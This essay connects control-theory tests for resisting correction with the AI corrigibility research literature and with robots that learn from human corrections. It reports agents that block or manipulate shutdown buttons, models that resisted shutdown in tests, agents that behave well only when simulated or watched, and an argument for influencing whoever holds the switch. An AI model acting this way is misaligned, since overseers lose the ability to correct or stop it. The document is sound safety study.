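Powers stated the rule that control systems control what they sense, and he applied it to people and animals as well as machines. Researchers can't read an animal's set point directly, so they need a way to find out what it is controlling. *To Mix or Not To Mix?*, a paper on evaluating psychological therapies, describes the procedure. The researcher guesses which variable the person is controlling, disturbs it and watches what happens. If the person cancels the disturbance's effect and keeps the variable in a particular state, the guess gains support. If the effect remains, the researcher drops the guess and tries another.

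*Living Control Systems*, a paper on honeybee behaviour, cites the knee jerk as a control system that looks like a simple response to a tap. The tap of a doctor's hammer on the tendon stretches the thigh muscle, which contracts against the stretch and makes the leg kick. The paper adds that researchers can identify a controlled variable only by disturbing it. For example, a room that stays at 68°F on a still, mild day may have a working thermostat or no thermostat.

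Powers (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, names two independent variables in a control loop, the disturbance and the reference signal. The original test varies only the disturbance. To find out whether a system resists correction, it needs two more steps:

1. Push the controlled variable and see whether the system pushes back.
2. Change the set point by its normal route. See whether the controlled variable follows, and whether anything changes the set point back.
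3. Switch the controller off. See whether anything gets in the way, and whether anything switches it on again.

A thermostat rejects disturbances but does not resist correction. When someone plugs in a heater nearby, the thermostat shuts off the furnace. When someone turns the dial, it brings the room to the new temperature and does not turn the dial back. If someone switches it off, it stays off.

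The test can produce both false negatives and false positives. On a mild day the furnace may already be off, so the thermostat can't oppose the heater and appears not to be controlling the temperature. A programmable thermostat that drops to 60°F at 10 p.m. will undo an occupant's earlier change to the dial, but it would have gone to 60°F at that hour anyway. Repeating the test with changes of different sizes at different times usually distinguishes real opposition from these cases, because real opposition begins when the change is made and increases with its size. The test also assumes that the system behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it, which is a safe assumption for a thermostat but false for some learning systems.

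### Software that restarts what an operator stops

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers, is a harder case. Its documentation page *Controllers* compares the software's control loops to a room thermostat, where the desired state corresponds to the dial setting and the current state to the temperature. Arslan, who spent years building such loops, makes the same comparison in *The feedback loops behind Kubernetes*. For example, a user declares that three copies of a program should run. Each copy runs in a unit called a Pod, and a controller keeps comparing the number of Pods with the number declared.

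If an operator deletes one of the Pods, a replacement appears. LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* explains that the replacement comes from a controller, one of many such loops that run inside a single process. To an operator trying to stop a misbehaving program, the replacement can look like defiance, because every copy they kill comes back. But deleting a Pod only disturbs the controlled variable, which is the number of running Pods. If the operator changes the set point by editing the declared number from three to zero, the controller removes the copies itself.

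Many organisations add a second loop on top. They keep the declared state in files under Git, a system that records every version of a file, and run a program such as Argo CD to apply those files to the cluster, the group of computers that Kubernetes manages. Engineers call this practice GitOps. A course by Panaversity gives an example in which the file in Git specifies three copies and someone uses a command to change the number on the cluster to ten. What happens next depends on an Argo CD option called self-heal. With automatic syncing from Git turned on, the possible outcomes are:

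| What the operator does | Self-heal off | Self-heal on |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes one of three Pods | Kubernetes replaces it | Kubernetes replaces it |
| Changes the number on the cluster to ten | Ten copies run | Argo CD changes the number back to three |
| Changes the number in Git to ten | Ten copies run | Ten copies run |

The number of copies set on the cluster is the Kubernetes controller's set point but Argo CD's controlled variable. When the operator changes it by command, the Kubernetes controller immediately starts seven more copies, and Argo CD then rejects the change as a disturbance. Whether this counts as resisting correction depends on which loop the operator was trying to correct. The combined system undoes a change to the inner set point, in Kubernetes, but accepts a change to the outer one, in Git. Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* describes how a change committed to Git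 reaches the cluster automatically.

In practice, an operator's ability to correct the system depends on whether they can change the outermost set point. An engineer called out at night may be able to issue commands to the cluster but lack permission to change the files in Git. Self-heal then reverts every change the engineer makes. The organisation may want this, because it keeps undocumented changes from lasting.

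Argo CD leaves self-heal off by default, but its documentation warns that a manual change may still not last. An application can draw its files from several sources, and a change in one of them can trigger a sync that overwrites what the operator did to another part of the application. The documentation suggests that operators consider turning off automatic syncing in such cases. An operator who disables self-heal and still loses a change might reasonably conclude that the software is resisting them, although the sync was not a response to their change.

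### Whether a simple regulator can resist correction

The claim that simple regulators never resist correction is mostly right. A natural argument for it has three premises: these regulators contain no model of the operator, they act only through their actuator, and they leave the switch alone. Each premise supports the claim less than it seems to. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) take a similar view in *Corrigibility*, a paper on controlling advanced AI systems. They write that it is straightforward to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button, and that the difficulty begins when an agent can consider options such as disabling the button or manipulating its programmers.

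Simple regulators have no model of the operator, but a controller doesn't need one to undo what a person does. Argo CD compares two versions of a setting, and the result is the same whether an engineer, an attacker or a software fault made the change. Without a model of the operator, however, a controller can't anticipate an intervention. A thermostat, for example, can't predict that an occupant is about to reach for the dial and act before they do.

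An actuator can take away the operator's remaining means of control. For example, if the level sensor on a pump that fills a cellar tank sticks at "low", the pump keeps running and the water soon covers the pump's own off switch. Something similar happened on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, where MCAS's nose-down trim added to the loads that probably made the trim wheel too heavy to turn. Neither controller represented the switch or the wheel, and the pump would have flooded the cellar even if the switch had been upstairs. This does not meet the definition of resisting correction, which requires acting so as to prevent it, but the operator still can't reach the switch. Designers therefore have to check what an actuator can do at its limits, as well as what the controller responds to.

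The last premise is false for some simple devices. A backup power supply measures the mains voltage and switches to its battery when the voltage drops. If somebody pulls the plug to stop the equipment, the device responds as it would to lightning hitting the power line, and the equipment keeps running. If two programs each restart the other, stopping them one at a time won't keep either one off. Argo CD's self-heal option is a line in a settings file, so a second self-healing loop could turn it back on whenever someone turned it off. In all of these cases, the controlled variable is the system's own operation, so ordinary disturbance rejection becomes resistance to being switched off.

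A simple regulator can resist correction only if a designer has made its set point or its operation the controlled variable of some loop, and then only through that loop's actuator. An engineer can find such loops by reading the design. The AI literature is mainly about agents that plan, which might find their own ways to stay switched on because staying on serves whatever goal they have.

### Corrigibility

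Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They list four minimum requirements. The system must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least report that they have broken. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds. A system can therefore fall short without resisting correction, as a thermostat does when it can be switched off but doesn't report a broken switch.

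The argument that agents will resist correction by default applies to agents that maximize a utility function, a score for how good each outcome is. Such an agent will usually score higher by its present function if it stays on and keeps that function than if people shut it down or rewrite it. So it has a reason to prevent shutdown and rewriting, even if it can tell that its programmers meant to give it a different goal.

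Soares and colleagues prove that rewarding an agent for shutting down when told to, the obvious remedy, can give it a reason to control whether the shutdown button is pressed. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 for normal work and 4 for obeying the button, and the programmers are equally likely to press it or not. The agent expects 7 if it leaves the button alone. If blocking the button reduces its reward by 1, it gets 9 by doing so, so it blocks the button. If the reward for obeying is 16 instead, the agent expects 13 if it leaves the button alone and 16 if it makes sure that somebody presses it, perhaps by misbehaving. If both rewards are 10, it has no reason to block the button or to get somebody to press it.

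A technique called utility indifference recalculates the reward for shutting down as circumstances change, so that the agent expects the same total reward whether or not its shutdown button is pressed. An agent built this way shuts down when someone presses the button, and it won't give up any reward to make a press less likely. However, it also won't give up any reward to keep the button working. If it writes control software for heavy machinery, for example, it won't make even a small effort to ensure that the machinery obeys the shutdown command.

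It also plans as if nobody will press the button, which produces odd behaviour. In one example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. The agent can instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. It then counts only the cases in which the button stays unpressed. Those are all heads, so it values the plan at 10. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal met all their requirements.

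Soares and colleagues also advise against leaving an agent with a reason to resist and then adding penalties for resisting. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating element. The occupant and the furnace competed in the same way, and the side with more authority determined the temperature. If an agent is very capable, its designers can't be confident that the penalty would outweigh its reason to resist.

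How widely the incentive applies is disputed. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an agent may have several goals, and that respect for people's wishes could outweigh the benefit of staying on. Thorstad also separates what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once someone has made a request. For example, a dog that would rather eat something foul off the street may still drop it when told to. Thorstad is partly responding to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and that an agent may also care about having ignored the request.

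That reply weakens the theorem as an argument that AI systems would cause a catastrophe, which is Thorstad's main target. It helps a designer less, because someone still has to build an agent that learns from the request or cares about it. In tests in 2025 and 2026, some leading AI models resisted shutdown in some situations, and clearer instructions reduced or removed the resistance.

Remedies can also significantly reduce an agent's performance. One proposal trains agents to have no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time. Thorstad describes a small grid game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays its shutdown. The trained agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, even though it can collect more coins in the long one, and it would do so however many coins the long game offered. For some machines, an owner might accept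 this loss in return for a shutdown switch that works.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) defends a narrower version of the incentive in terms close to those of control engineering. Clark describes human oversight as an "uncontrolled variable" that lowers how well an agent with a settled goal can expect to achieve it. A goal is settled when the agent sees no corrective value in an override, either as evidence about the goal or as a fix for its own mistakes. Clark argues that even a correctly specified goal of human welfare would not remove the incentive. Such a goal rules out harming people in general, but the agent could still influence the few who hold the switch so that they never use it, because their welfare is a tiny part of the total.

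Clark presents this as an incentive, not a prediction, and accepts that people disagree about how many real systems have settled goals. The extended version of Powers's test could miss an agent that did behave this way, because the button would still work but no one would ever choose to press it.

### The off-switch game

An agent that is unsure of its goal may have a reason to leave its off switch working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this with one human and one robot. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the human. It can act at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which is worth zero; or announce the action and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

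Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the human knows the true value and decides rationally, waiting is worth 6 on average, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. So the robot does better by 4 if it leaves the switch working. The paper proves that this advantage is always positive if the human is rational and the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

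The result changes if the robot treats the human as an ordinary part of its environment. Suppose it expects someone to press the switch half the time, regardless of whether the action is good. Waiting is then worth only 1, half the value of acting at once, so the robot should disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a press to a lightning strike. A thermostat treats a portable heater the same way, as an influence that carries no information about what anyone wants. The robot will leave its switch alone only if it treats the press as evidence about the goal. Some robots that learn from physical corrections treat a push on the arm as this kind of evidence.

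The human also has to be a good enough judge. With the numbers above, waiting is better than acting at once only if the human chooses correctly more than 60% of the time. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the child switch it off. A robot that is certain of its goal will wait only if it believes the human never makes a mistake.

Later work varied these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows the robot any beliefs about the value of its action and the human any pattern of mistakes. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the human send the machine a message about their preferences, and again found that the machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) obtains similar behaviour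 with an agent that chooses at each step between acting and asking, and uses rewards to learn when asking is worthwhile.

An agent's uncertainty helps only if it covers the mistake the human is trying to correct. Soares and colleagues raised this problem a year before the off-switch game. They imagined an agent that was built to maximize people's inner satisfaction and was unsure only about what produces it. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist if people tried to turn it off to stop the drugging.

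*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of such errors. In its game, the robot has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function, which makes a harmful action look good. When the error is present, the human loses 50 half of the time if the robot acts on it. The average loss from the error is therefore 2.5, and no outcome gives the human more than 2, so the human expects a net loss whatever orders they give. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot still calculates a higher reward for the harmful action and ignores the command.

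If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command, the human's expected gain is 0.9. The human gives a safe order first and then shuts the robot down, which gains 1 if the robot works properly and nothing if it is faulty. But if the robot can find a route that avoids the places where the command works, the faulty version takes that route and the human again expects a loss.

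Carey's objection is serious because people most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake they didn't foresee. *Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions that together are enough for a robot of this kind to respond properly to shutdown requests. Two of them are that the robot knows what the human has observed and that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown, and few emergencies would meet both. The reset in MCAS, a much simpler machine, also depended on an assumption about the operator that proved wrong.

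### Safe interruptibility

Another approach is to prevent the agent from learning from interruptions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The interruptions lower the reward for going outside, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, and another robot might learn to disable its stop button.

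Orseau and Armstrong traced the problem to treating the interruption as part of the environment, where the agent learns to avoid it like any other obstacle that reduces its reward. They made the interruption part of the agent instead. When the operator presses the button, a different set of rules temporarily chooses the agent's actions, as though the agent had chosen them itself. In thermostat terms, the person replaces the controller's output while the controller keeps running.

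An agent is safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it still ends up acting as though nobody will interrupt it again. The paper gives an example in which an agent learns to avoid interruption instead. The agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step by also visiting a place where an operator interrupts it at least half the time. An interrupted step there earns nothing, and each later step counts half as much as the one before. Staying put is worth 1.8 in total, while visiting is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 with them, so an agent that takes the interruptions into account stays away.

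Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard learning methods, respond differently to interruption. Both keep a table of how much each action is worth in each situation, and both update an action's value using the value of the next action. Q-learning uses the best next action available, so its update is the same even if the operator forces a worse one. Sarsa uses the next action the agent actually took, so forced actions lower its estimates and it learns to avoid interruption. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this by having Sarsa use the action its own rules would have chosen. The guarantee that interruptions won't bias learning holds only in the long run, and the interruptions can't be certain from the start, because the agent still has to explore.

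In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) classes interruptibility as one part of corrigibility. It prevents an agent from learning to avoid interruptions, but gives it no reason to repair a broken interrupt button or to be honest with its programmers.

Langlois and Everitt extended the analysis in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) and found a drawback. They trained four kinds of agent in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then became random, which made its goal harder to reach.

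| Learning method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the action its own rules would choose | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the action it actually took | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies, which adjust the whole set of rules to raise total reward | Yes | No |

When a supervisor stops an agent, or when the agent is drunk on whisky, the action it carries out differs from the one it chose. An agent trained to ignore this difference leaves its off switch alone but also fails to protect itself from damage. Designers can get the right behaviour in both cases if they treat the whisky's effects as part of the environment and the supervisor's interruptions as changes to the agent's own actions. They therefore have to decide in advance which influences are instructions, much as they do when they draw the boundary between a controller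 and its disturbances.

Langlois and Everitt also tested agents under a supervisor who first simulated what the agent would do. The reward had a flaw that the agent could exploit, and if it did so in the simulation, the supervisor stopped it in the real task. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both settings, so the supervisor kept stopping it. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategies behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. An engineer who applied Powers's test in that simulation would have approved the wrong agent. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning is preferable even though it earned less reward, because it made the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

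Ignoring interruptions is also the wrong response when an agent ought to prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that its owners stop every night at 2 a.m. for an hour. It should finish its task or put down what it is carrying before then, which it can't do if it acts as though nobody will interrupt it. They leave this case open and say it may need a completely different solution.

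## Treating an intervention as information about the goal

Some designers build robots that learn from human interventions, whereas safe interruptibility stops interruptions from changing what an agent learns. A push on such a robot's arm counts as evidence that its goal is wrong, much as pressing the switch does in the off-switch game.

### Three responses to a push

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a coffee mug from a cabinet to a table. Someone nearby thinks the mug would break if it fell from that height, so they push the arm down. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to compare the ways a robot can respond.

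Under stiff position control, the arm follows its planned path however the person pushes it. The controller has a high gain or integral action, so it cancels the push as the thermostat cancelled the effect of the portable heater. The arm feels almost rigid to the person.

Impedance control, the most common approach in physical human-robot interaction, makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to the planned path. A steady push moves the arm by the force divided by the spring's stiffness. A push of 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water, moves the arm 10 cm at a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and 1 cm at 2,000. The spring is a proportional controller with a deliberately low gain, which makes contact safer. But when the person lets go, the spring pulls the arm back to the original path and the mug is too high again, so the person has to hold the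 arm down until the mug reaches the table.

A robot that learns from corrections changes its planned path. It can still use impedance control to follow its current plan, so the arm feels much the same during the push.

| Response | While the person pushes | After the person lets go |
|---|---|---|
| Stiff position control | The arm barely moves | It continues on the original path |
| Impedance control | The arm gives way like a spring | It returns to the original path |
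| Learning from correction | The arm gives way like a spring | It follows a new, lower path |

The controller's set point is the planned path, which moves with time. Impedance control rejects a person's push more gently but does not change the set point, whereas a system that learns from the push uses it to change the set point.

### From a push to a new objective

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) presented the method, and the 2021 paper extended it. The method describes each path by its features, such as its length, its height above the table and the tilt of the cup. Each feature has a weight for how much it matters, and a path's score is the weighted sum of its features. The robot has only an estimate of the right weights, which the person knows.

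A robot can learn about the right weights from a push only if its model of the person makes that push more likely under some weights than others. Losey and colleagues point out that treating people's actions as random disturbances amounts to assuming that the probability of a push doesn't depend on the right weights. They assume instead that people tend to make pushes that improve the path according to those weights.

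Calculating the best response exactly would take too long while somebody is pushing. The robot therefore keeps one best estimate of the weights, and it plans as if nobody will push again, so that it never relies on a person to move it. It repeats these steps throughout the task:

1. It plans the path with the highest score under its present weights.
2. It follows that path using impedance control.
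3. When a person pushes, it bends the planned path in the direction of the push. The bend spreads smoothly to neighbouring points, and the two ends stay fixed. The result is a guess at the path the person wants.
4. It compares the features of the bent path with those of the planned one.
5. It changes the weights in proportion to the differences, then plans again.

For each feature, the update in step 5 is:

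new weight = old weight + α × (value on the bent path − value on the planned path)

The learning rate α sets how much one push changes the weights. The rule comes from choosing weights that maximize how far the bent path scores above the planned one, minus a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the earlier weights.

Suppose the robot scores paths on shortness, with a fixed weight of 1, and on closeness to the table, with a weight of 0.1. It is following a high path whose closeness is 0.3. The person's push bends this into a path with a closeness of 0.6. If α is 0.5, the weight on closeness rises by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, to 0.25. That is enough to change which of two paths scores best:

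| Path | Shortness | Closeness to table | Score before the push | Score after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.03 | 1.075 |
| Low | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 1.10 |

The robot now takes the low path for the rest of the task, and would also stay low over a second table the person never mentioned. The weights are a running total of past corrections, so the rule resembles integral action. But while the thermostat's integrator built up output that opposed the occupant's heater, this rule accumulates changes in the direction of the push until the person has no reason to keep pushing.

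By design, the arm still resists a little during the push. If the robot constantly replanned from wherever the person had moved the arm, the person would feel no resistance and could not tell by touch where the robot was heading or whether it needed another correction.

### What the user studies found

The 2017 paper tested the method on 10 people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds, and the 2021 paper reports the same study. Each person used a robot arm both with impedance control alone and with learning added, in an order that varied between people. The arm tilted a cup in one task, carried it too high in another and carried it over a laptop in the third. The researchers chose the right behaviour and showed it to the participants, who then had to get the arm to do it while pushing as little as possible.

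People pushed with less force and for less time when the robot learned, and the robot's path was closer to the right one. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of the task at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for impedance control alone. However, they did not find it more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push "sometimes it would seem to fall into another mode".

The comparison's design favoured the learning robot, which already had a weight for the one feature that was wrong. The robot with impedance control could not retain anything from a push, so people had to keep correcting it. The study shows that the learning method works quickly enough on a real arm when only one feature is wrong and the robot already has a weight for it. The finding on predictability matters more for machines such as aircraft, where an operator needs to know what a push will do before making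 it.

### Clumsy pushes and missing features

A person who pushes an arm down may accidentally tilt the cup. Suppose the robot has a third feature, uprightness, with a weight of 0.4, and the push lowers the feature's value from 0.9 to 0.7. The update reduces the weight to 0.3. This makes the robot more likely to spill the coffee, and the person has to make another correction to restore the weight.

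As a remedy, Losey and colleagues tried updating only the feature that changed most. In the example, closeness changed by 0.3 and uprightness by 0.2, so the robot would leave the weight on uprightness at 0.4. In a test with 12 people, the robot ended with better weights when it updated one feature at a time, if both the height and the tilt were wrong at the start. When only the height was wrong, the robot protected the cup's angle better but learned the height less accurately. Participants felt they had to undo fewer mistakes with the one-feature rule, but they did not push for less time or with less force.

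The problem is harder when the person is correcting something for which the robot has no feature. The robot will then attribute the push to the features it does have, and learn something false. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate how well its features can explain each push before learning from it.

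Suppose the robot tracks only the arm's height. After a push, it calculates the smallest push that would have changed the height by the same amount. If the person pushed about that hard, height explains the push well. If they pushed much harder and mostly sideways, they probably wanted something else. The robot's confidence in the height explanation is inversely proportional to the difference between the squares of the two forces. For a 10-newton push, its confidence is therefore about nine times higher when the smallest sufficient push was 9.5 newtons than when it was 3 newtons.

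The robot converts this confidence into a probability that its features explain the push, and scales the update by that probability. If the probability in the mug example were 20%, the weight on closeness would rise by 0.03 instead of 0.15, and the robot would keep to the high path.

Another study with 12 participants compared this method with ordinary learning. When people corrected a feature that the robot tracked, the two methods did equally well. When they corrected one that it did not track, the robot ended closer to the right behaviour with this method, and people reported less unintended learning. Their ratings of how well the robot understood or completed the task did not differ significantly between the methods. This is unsurprising, because keeping the robot from learning something false does not teach it what the person wanted.

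The method can also infer the wrong goal with high confidence. In a related test, people guided a robot arm to keep a cup of coffee away from their bodies, and some of their paths happened to avoid a laptop as well. The robot had a feature for the laptop but none for the person, so it treated those paths as strong evidence about the laptop.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot that cannot explain a correction might stop and ask, or might dismiss it and carry on. Dismissing it is another case of disturbance rejection. A person who pushes the robot for a reason its designers did not foresee is then no better off than the occupant with the portable heater, and such reasons are often the important ones. Asking is slower but usually better when ignoring a real correction could do harm.

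Learning from corrections also assumes that people intervene when the robot is about to fail and leave it alone otherwise. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 60 people, who each supervised a robot arm as it placed 64 coloured shapes in matching holes. Without intervention, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the others. People made more unnecessary corrections to the competent robot and withheld more necessary ones from the incompetent robot, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Treating the absence of a correction as approval would therefore lead to errors most often when the robot is performing badly.

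### Timing, edited scenes and held buttons

The update rule uses the direction of a push but ignores what the robot was doing before it. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, found that the timing of a person's correction helps a robot infer the intended goal as soon as the correction begins, but adds little once the robot needs the goal's precise location.

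In November 2026, Wang and Fitzgerald extended this to 876 corrections from 120 people in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*. They trained one model on the assumption that the person sees the robot's behaviour as getting steadily worse until they intervene, and another on the assumption that each moment of the corrected path is better than the matching moment of the planned one. The first model was better at predicting when a correction would come, with an error of about one second, while the other was better at inferring the goal. A combination of the two did well at both, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

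The researchers have not yet used these models to control a robot. A robot that could forecast a correction might change course before anyone had to touch it. Unlike the thermostat, it could anticipate an intervention, so its designers would need to make sure that it used the forecast to fix its behaviour and not to avoid the person's hand.

Other recent work tries to make the correction itself less ambiguous. Dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also lengthens the arm's path and moves it away from the edge of the table, and the person may have intended any of these changes. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, let a person move the laptop instead, in a virtual scene, while the robot repeats the same motion. Because only the laptop has changed, the correction must be about the laptop. In one test with a cup next to the laptop,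 no model could learn from pushes on the arm that the laptop was the thing to avoid, but one model learned this from edits to the scene. The researchers made the edits themselves, so it remains unclear how well ordinary users would do.

A designer can also limit what the robot learns from a correction. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), people's corrections determine when the robot may depart from its usual behaviour and which combinations of joint movements it may try. The robot then finds the best change by trial and error, judging each attempt by its success at the task. This method suits clumsy corrections because the robot never copies the person's exact movement, but it works less well for preferences. For example, a robot can successfully deliver a mug while carrying it higher than its owner likes.

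*PAKT* (2026) has the person hold down a button while guiding the arm. The button pauses the robot's own behaviour, and the system records the guided movement as training data. The button also provides a signal that a disturbance observer lacks, which distinguishes a deliberate correction from a bump. However, the button must be within reach, and people who grab an arm in alarm may not press it first.

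### When a person nearby is a disturbance

Much of what people do around a robot has nothing to do with its goal. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, built 168 simulated kitchen scenes in which a person gets in a robot's way while doing something else. Any contact between the two counts as a failure. The scenes fall into four groups:

| What the person does | What the robot should do |
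|---|---|
| Blocks the robot's route, for example by mopping | Wait or go around |
| Moves an object that the robot needs | Adapt to the new position |
| Changes a fixture, for example by closing the fridge | Restore it or change the plan |
| Works close by, for example by chopping food | Carry on while keeping clear |

A robot that treated the mopping as a correction might avoid that part of the floor permanently. It does better to treat the person as a disturbance and keep its goal. It stops, waits or moves aside instead of opposing the person with force as the autopilot at Nagoya did, because its designers count touching the person as worse than finishing late.

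The best of four pretrained control programs succeeded in 61.9% of scenes without a person and 20.8% of scenes with one. Chen and colleagues then added an AI agent that supervises the program and writes a small piece of monitoring code, called a tripwire, for each action. A tripwire might stop the robot if somebody comes within 0.3 metres. On a real robot, each check took 0.24 seconds on average, while the agent needed 4.3 seconds to make a decision, so the robot could stop long before the agent had decided what to do next.

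In simulation, the tripwires raised the share of scenes without contact to 81.3%, from 61.3% for an agent that regained control only after each action ended. These figures count only scenes that the robot could solve with nobody there. The share was also 61.3% when the agent could not rewrite its first tripwire. On a real robot that had to hang up a mug or a towel while somebody interfered, the system succeeded in 25 of 40 trials, compared with 5 for the agent without tripwires and 1 for the control program alone.

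The third group of scenes is the least convincing as a guide to real kitchens. The simulated person closes the fridge without meaning anything by it, so reopening it is correct. A real person may have closed it because the food was getting warm. In that case, a robot that keeps reopening the door is undoing an instruction it didn't recognise. The benchmark's script determines which actions are incidental, but a household robot would have to infer this or ask.

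### Thermostats and blinds that meet manual changes

The same choice arises in buildings, without any physical contact. Turning a thermostat's dial is already an instruction, but a thermostat that learns from manual changes must also estimate when and for how long the instruction applies. An occupant who turns the dial from 68°F to 72°F at 7 a.m. on a Tuesday may want 72°F every morning, only on working days, or only until they get over a cold. A thermostat that waits for several similar changes before altering its schedule will make fewer wrong guesses, but the occupant has to keep turning the dial until then.

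Suppose a controller lowers an office blind whenever sunlight passes a threshold, and an occupant raises it again. If the controller lowers the blind at its next reading, it has treated the occupant's choice as a disturbance. In field studies of automated blinds by Reinhart and Voss (2003) and by Meerbeek and colleagues (2014), occupants reversed the automatic movements or turned the automation off.

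A controller could learn from such reversals by raising the threshold for that room. This would help an occupant who wants more light. It would help less if the occupant wanted to see out, because a controller that measures only brightness has no feature for the view and would learn the wrong lesson, as the robot did with the laptop. The controller also has to learn early, because occupants who have turned the automation off no longer make corrections it could learn from.

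## Switching to manual control and back

A person who switches a controller to manual gets the result they want at once, because the controller's output no longer reaches the actuator. But many controllers keep measuring and calculating, which can cause trouble when the person switches back to automatic.

### Integrator windup

In the earlier room, 10 units of heat hold the set point of 20 °C when it is 10 °C outdoors, and the integral controller changes the furnace's output by 0.5 units per minute for each degree of error. An operator switches to manual, sets the furnace to 14 units and holds the room at 24 °C for ten minutes.

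The set point is still 20 °C, so the error is −4 degrees and the integral falls by 2 units a minute. After ten minutes, the integral has reached −20 units. Adding this to the 10 units the furnace was supplying at the start gives a computed output of −10, which a furnace cannot supply.

When the operator switches back to automatic, the furnace drops from 14 units to zero. A room that responded instantly would fall to the outdoor temperature, 10 °C. The error would be +10 degrees and the integral would recover by 5 units a minute. The furnace would therefore stay off for two minutes, then need nearly five more minutes to bring the room up to 19 °C. A real room would not cool as far, but the fault gets worse the longer the override lasts. After an hour of manual control, the furnace would stay off for 22 minutes.

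Engineers call this integrator windup. The integral keeps building up while the controller has no effect on what it is measuring. This can also happen in automatic mode, when the actuator reaches its limit. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) simulate a car on cruise control that meets a hill so steep that the car slows down even with the throttle fully open. The car regains its set speed 20 seconds after reaching the hill, but by then the integral is so large that the throttle stays fully open. The car overshoots that speed and takes another 15 seconds to settle. An occupant with a large portable heater could cause windup in the same way, by keeping the room too warm after the furnace has turned off.

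In buildings, windup often happens at night. In *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) simulated a heating system that was off for eight hours while its controller kept running. When the heating came back on, the valve stayed fully open and the room temperature overshot its set point by more than 6 °C. The overshoot was less than 0.5 °C when they either disabled the controller whenever the heating was off or made it track the output actually applied.

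### Tracking the applied output

Tracking, also called back-calculation, adds a term to the rule that updates the integral:

dI/dt = Ki·e + (u_applied − u_computed)/Tt

- dI/dt is how fast the integral I changes.
- Ki·e is ordinary integral action, the integral gain multiplied by the error.
- u_applied is what the actuator actually receives.
- u_computed is what the controller would send if it were in charge and the actuator had no limits.
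- Tt is the tracking time, which sets how quickly the controller's output moves towards the applied one.

The controller repeats these steps, typically many times a minute:

1. Measure the temperature and calculate the error.
2. Calculate u_computed from the error and the stored integral.
3. In automatic mode, limit u_computed to what the furnace can supply and use the result as u_applied. In manual mode, use the operator's setting as u_applied.
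4. Send u_applied to the furnace.
5. Update the integral with the formula above.

In normal automatic operation, the applied and computed outputs are equal, so the extra term is zero. It takes effect only when an operator or a limit makes them differ. Sala's (2023) Spanish lecture slides, *Controladores PID con "tracking mode"*, treat both cases as the same problem. Engineers call it "anti-windup" when the actuator has reached a limit and "bumpless transfer" when somebody switches between manual and automatic.

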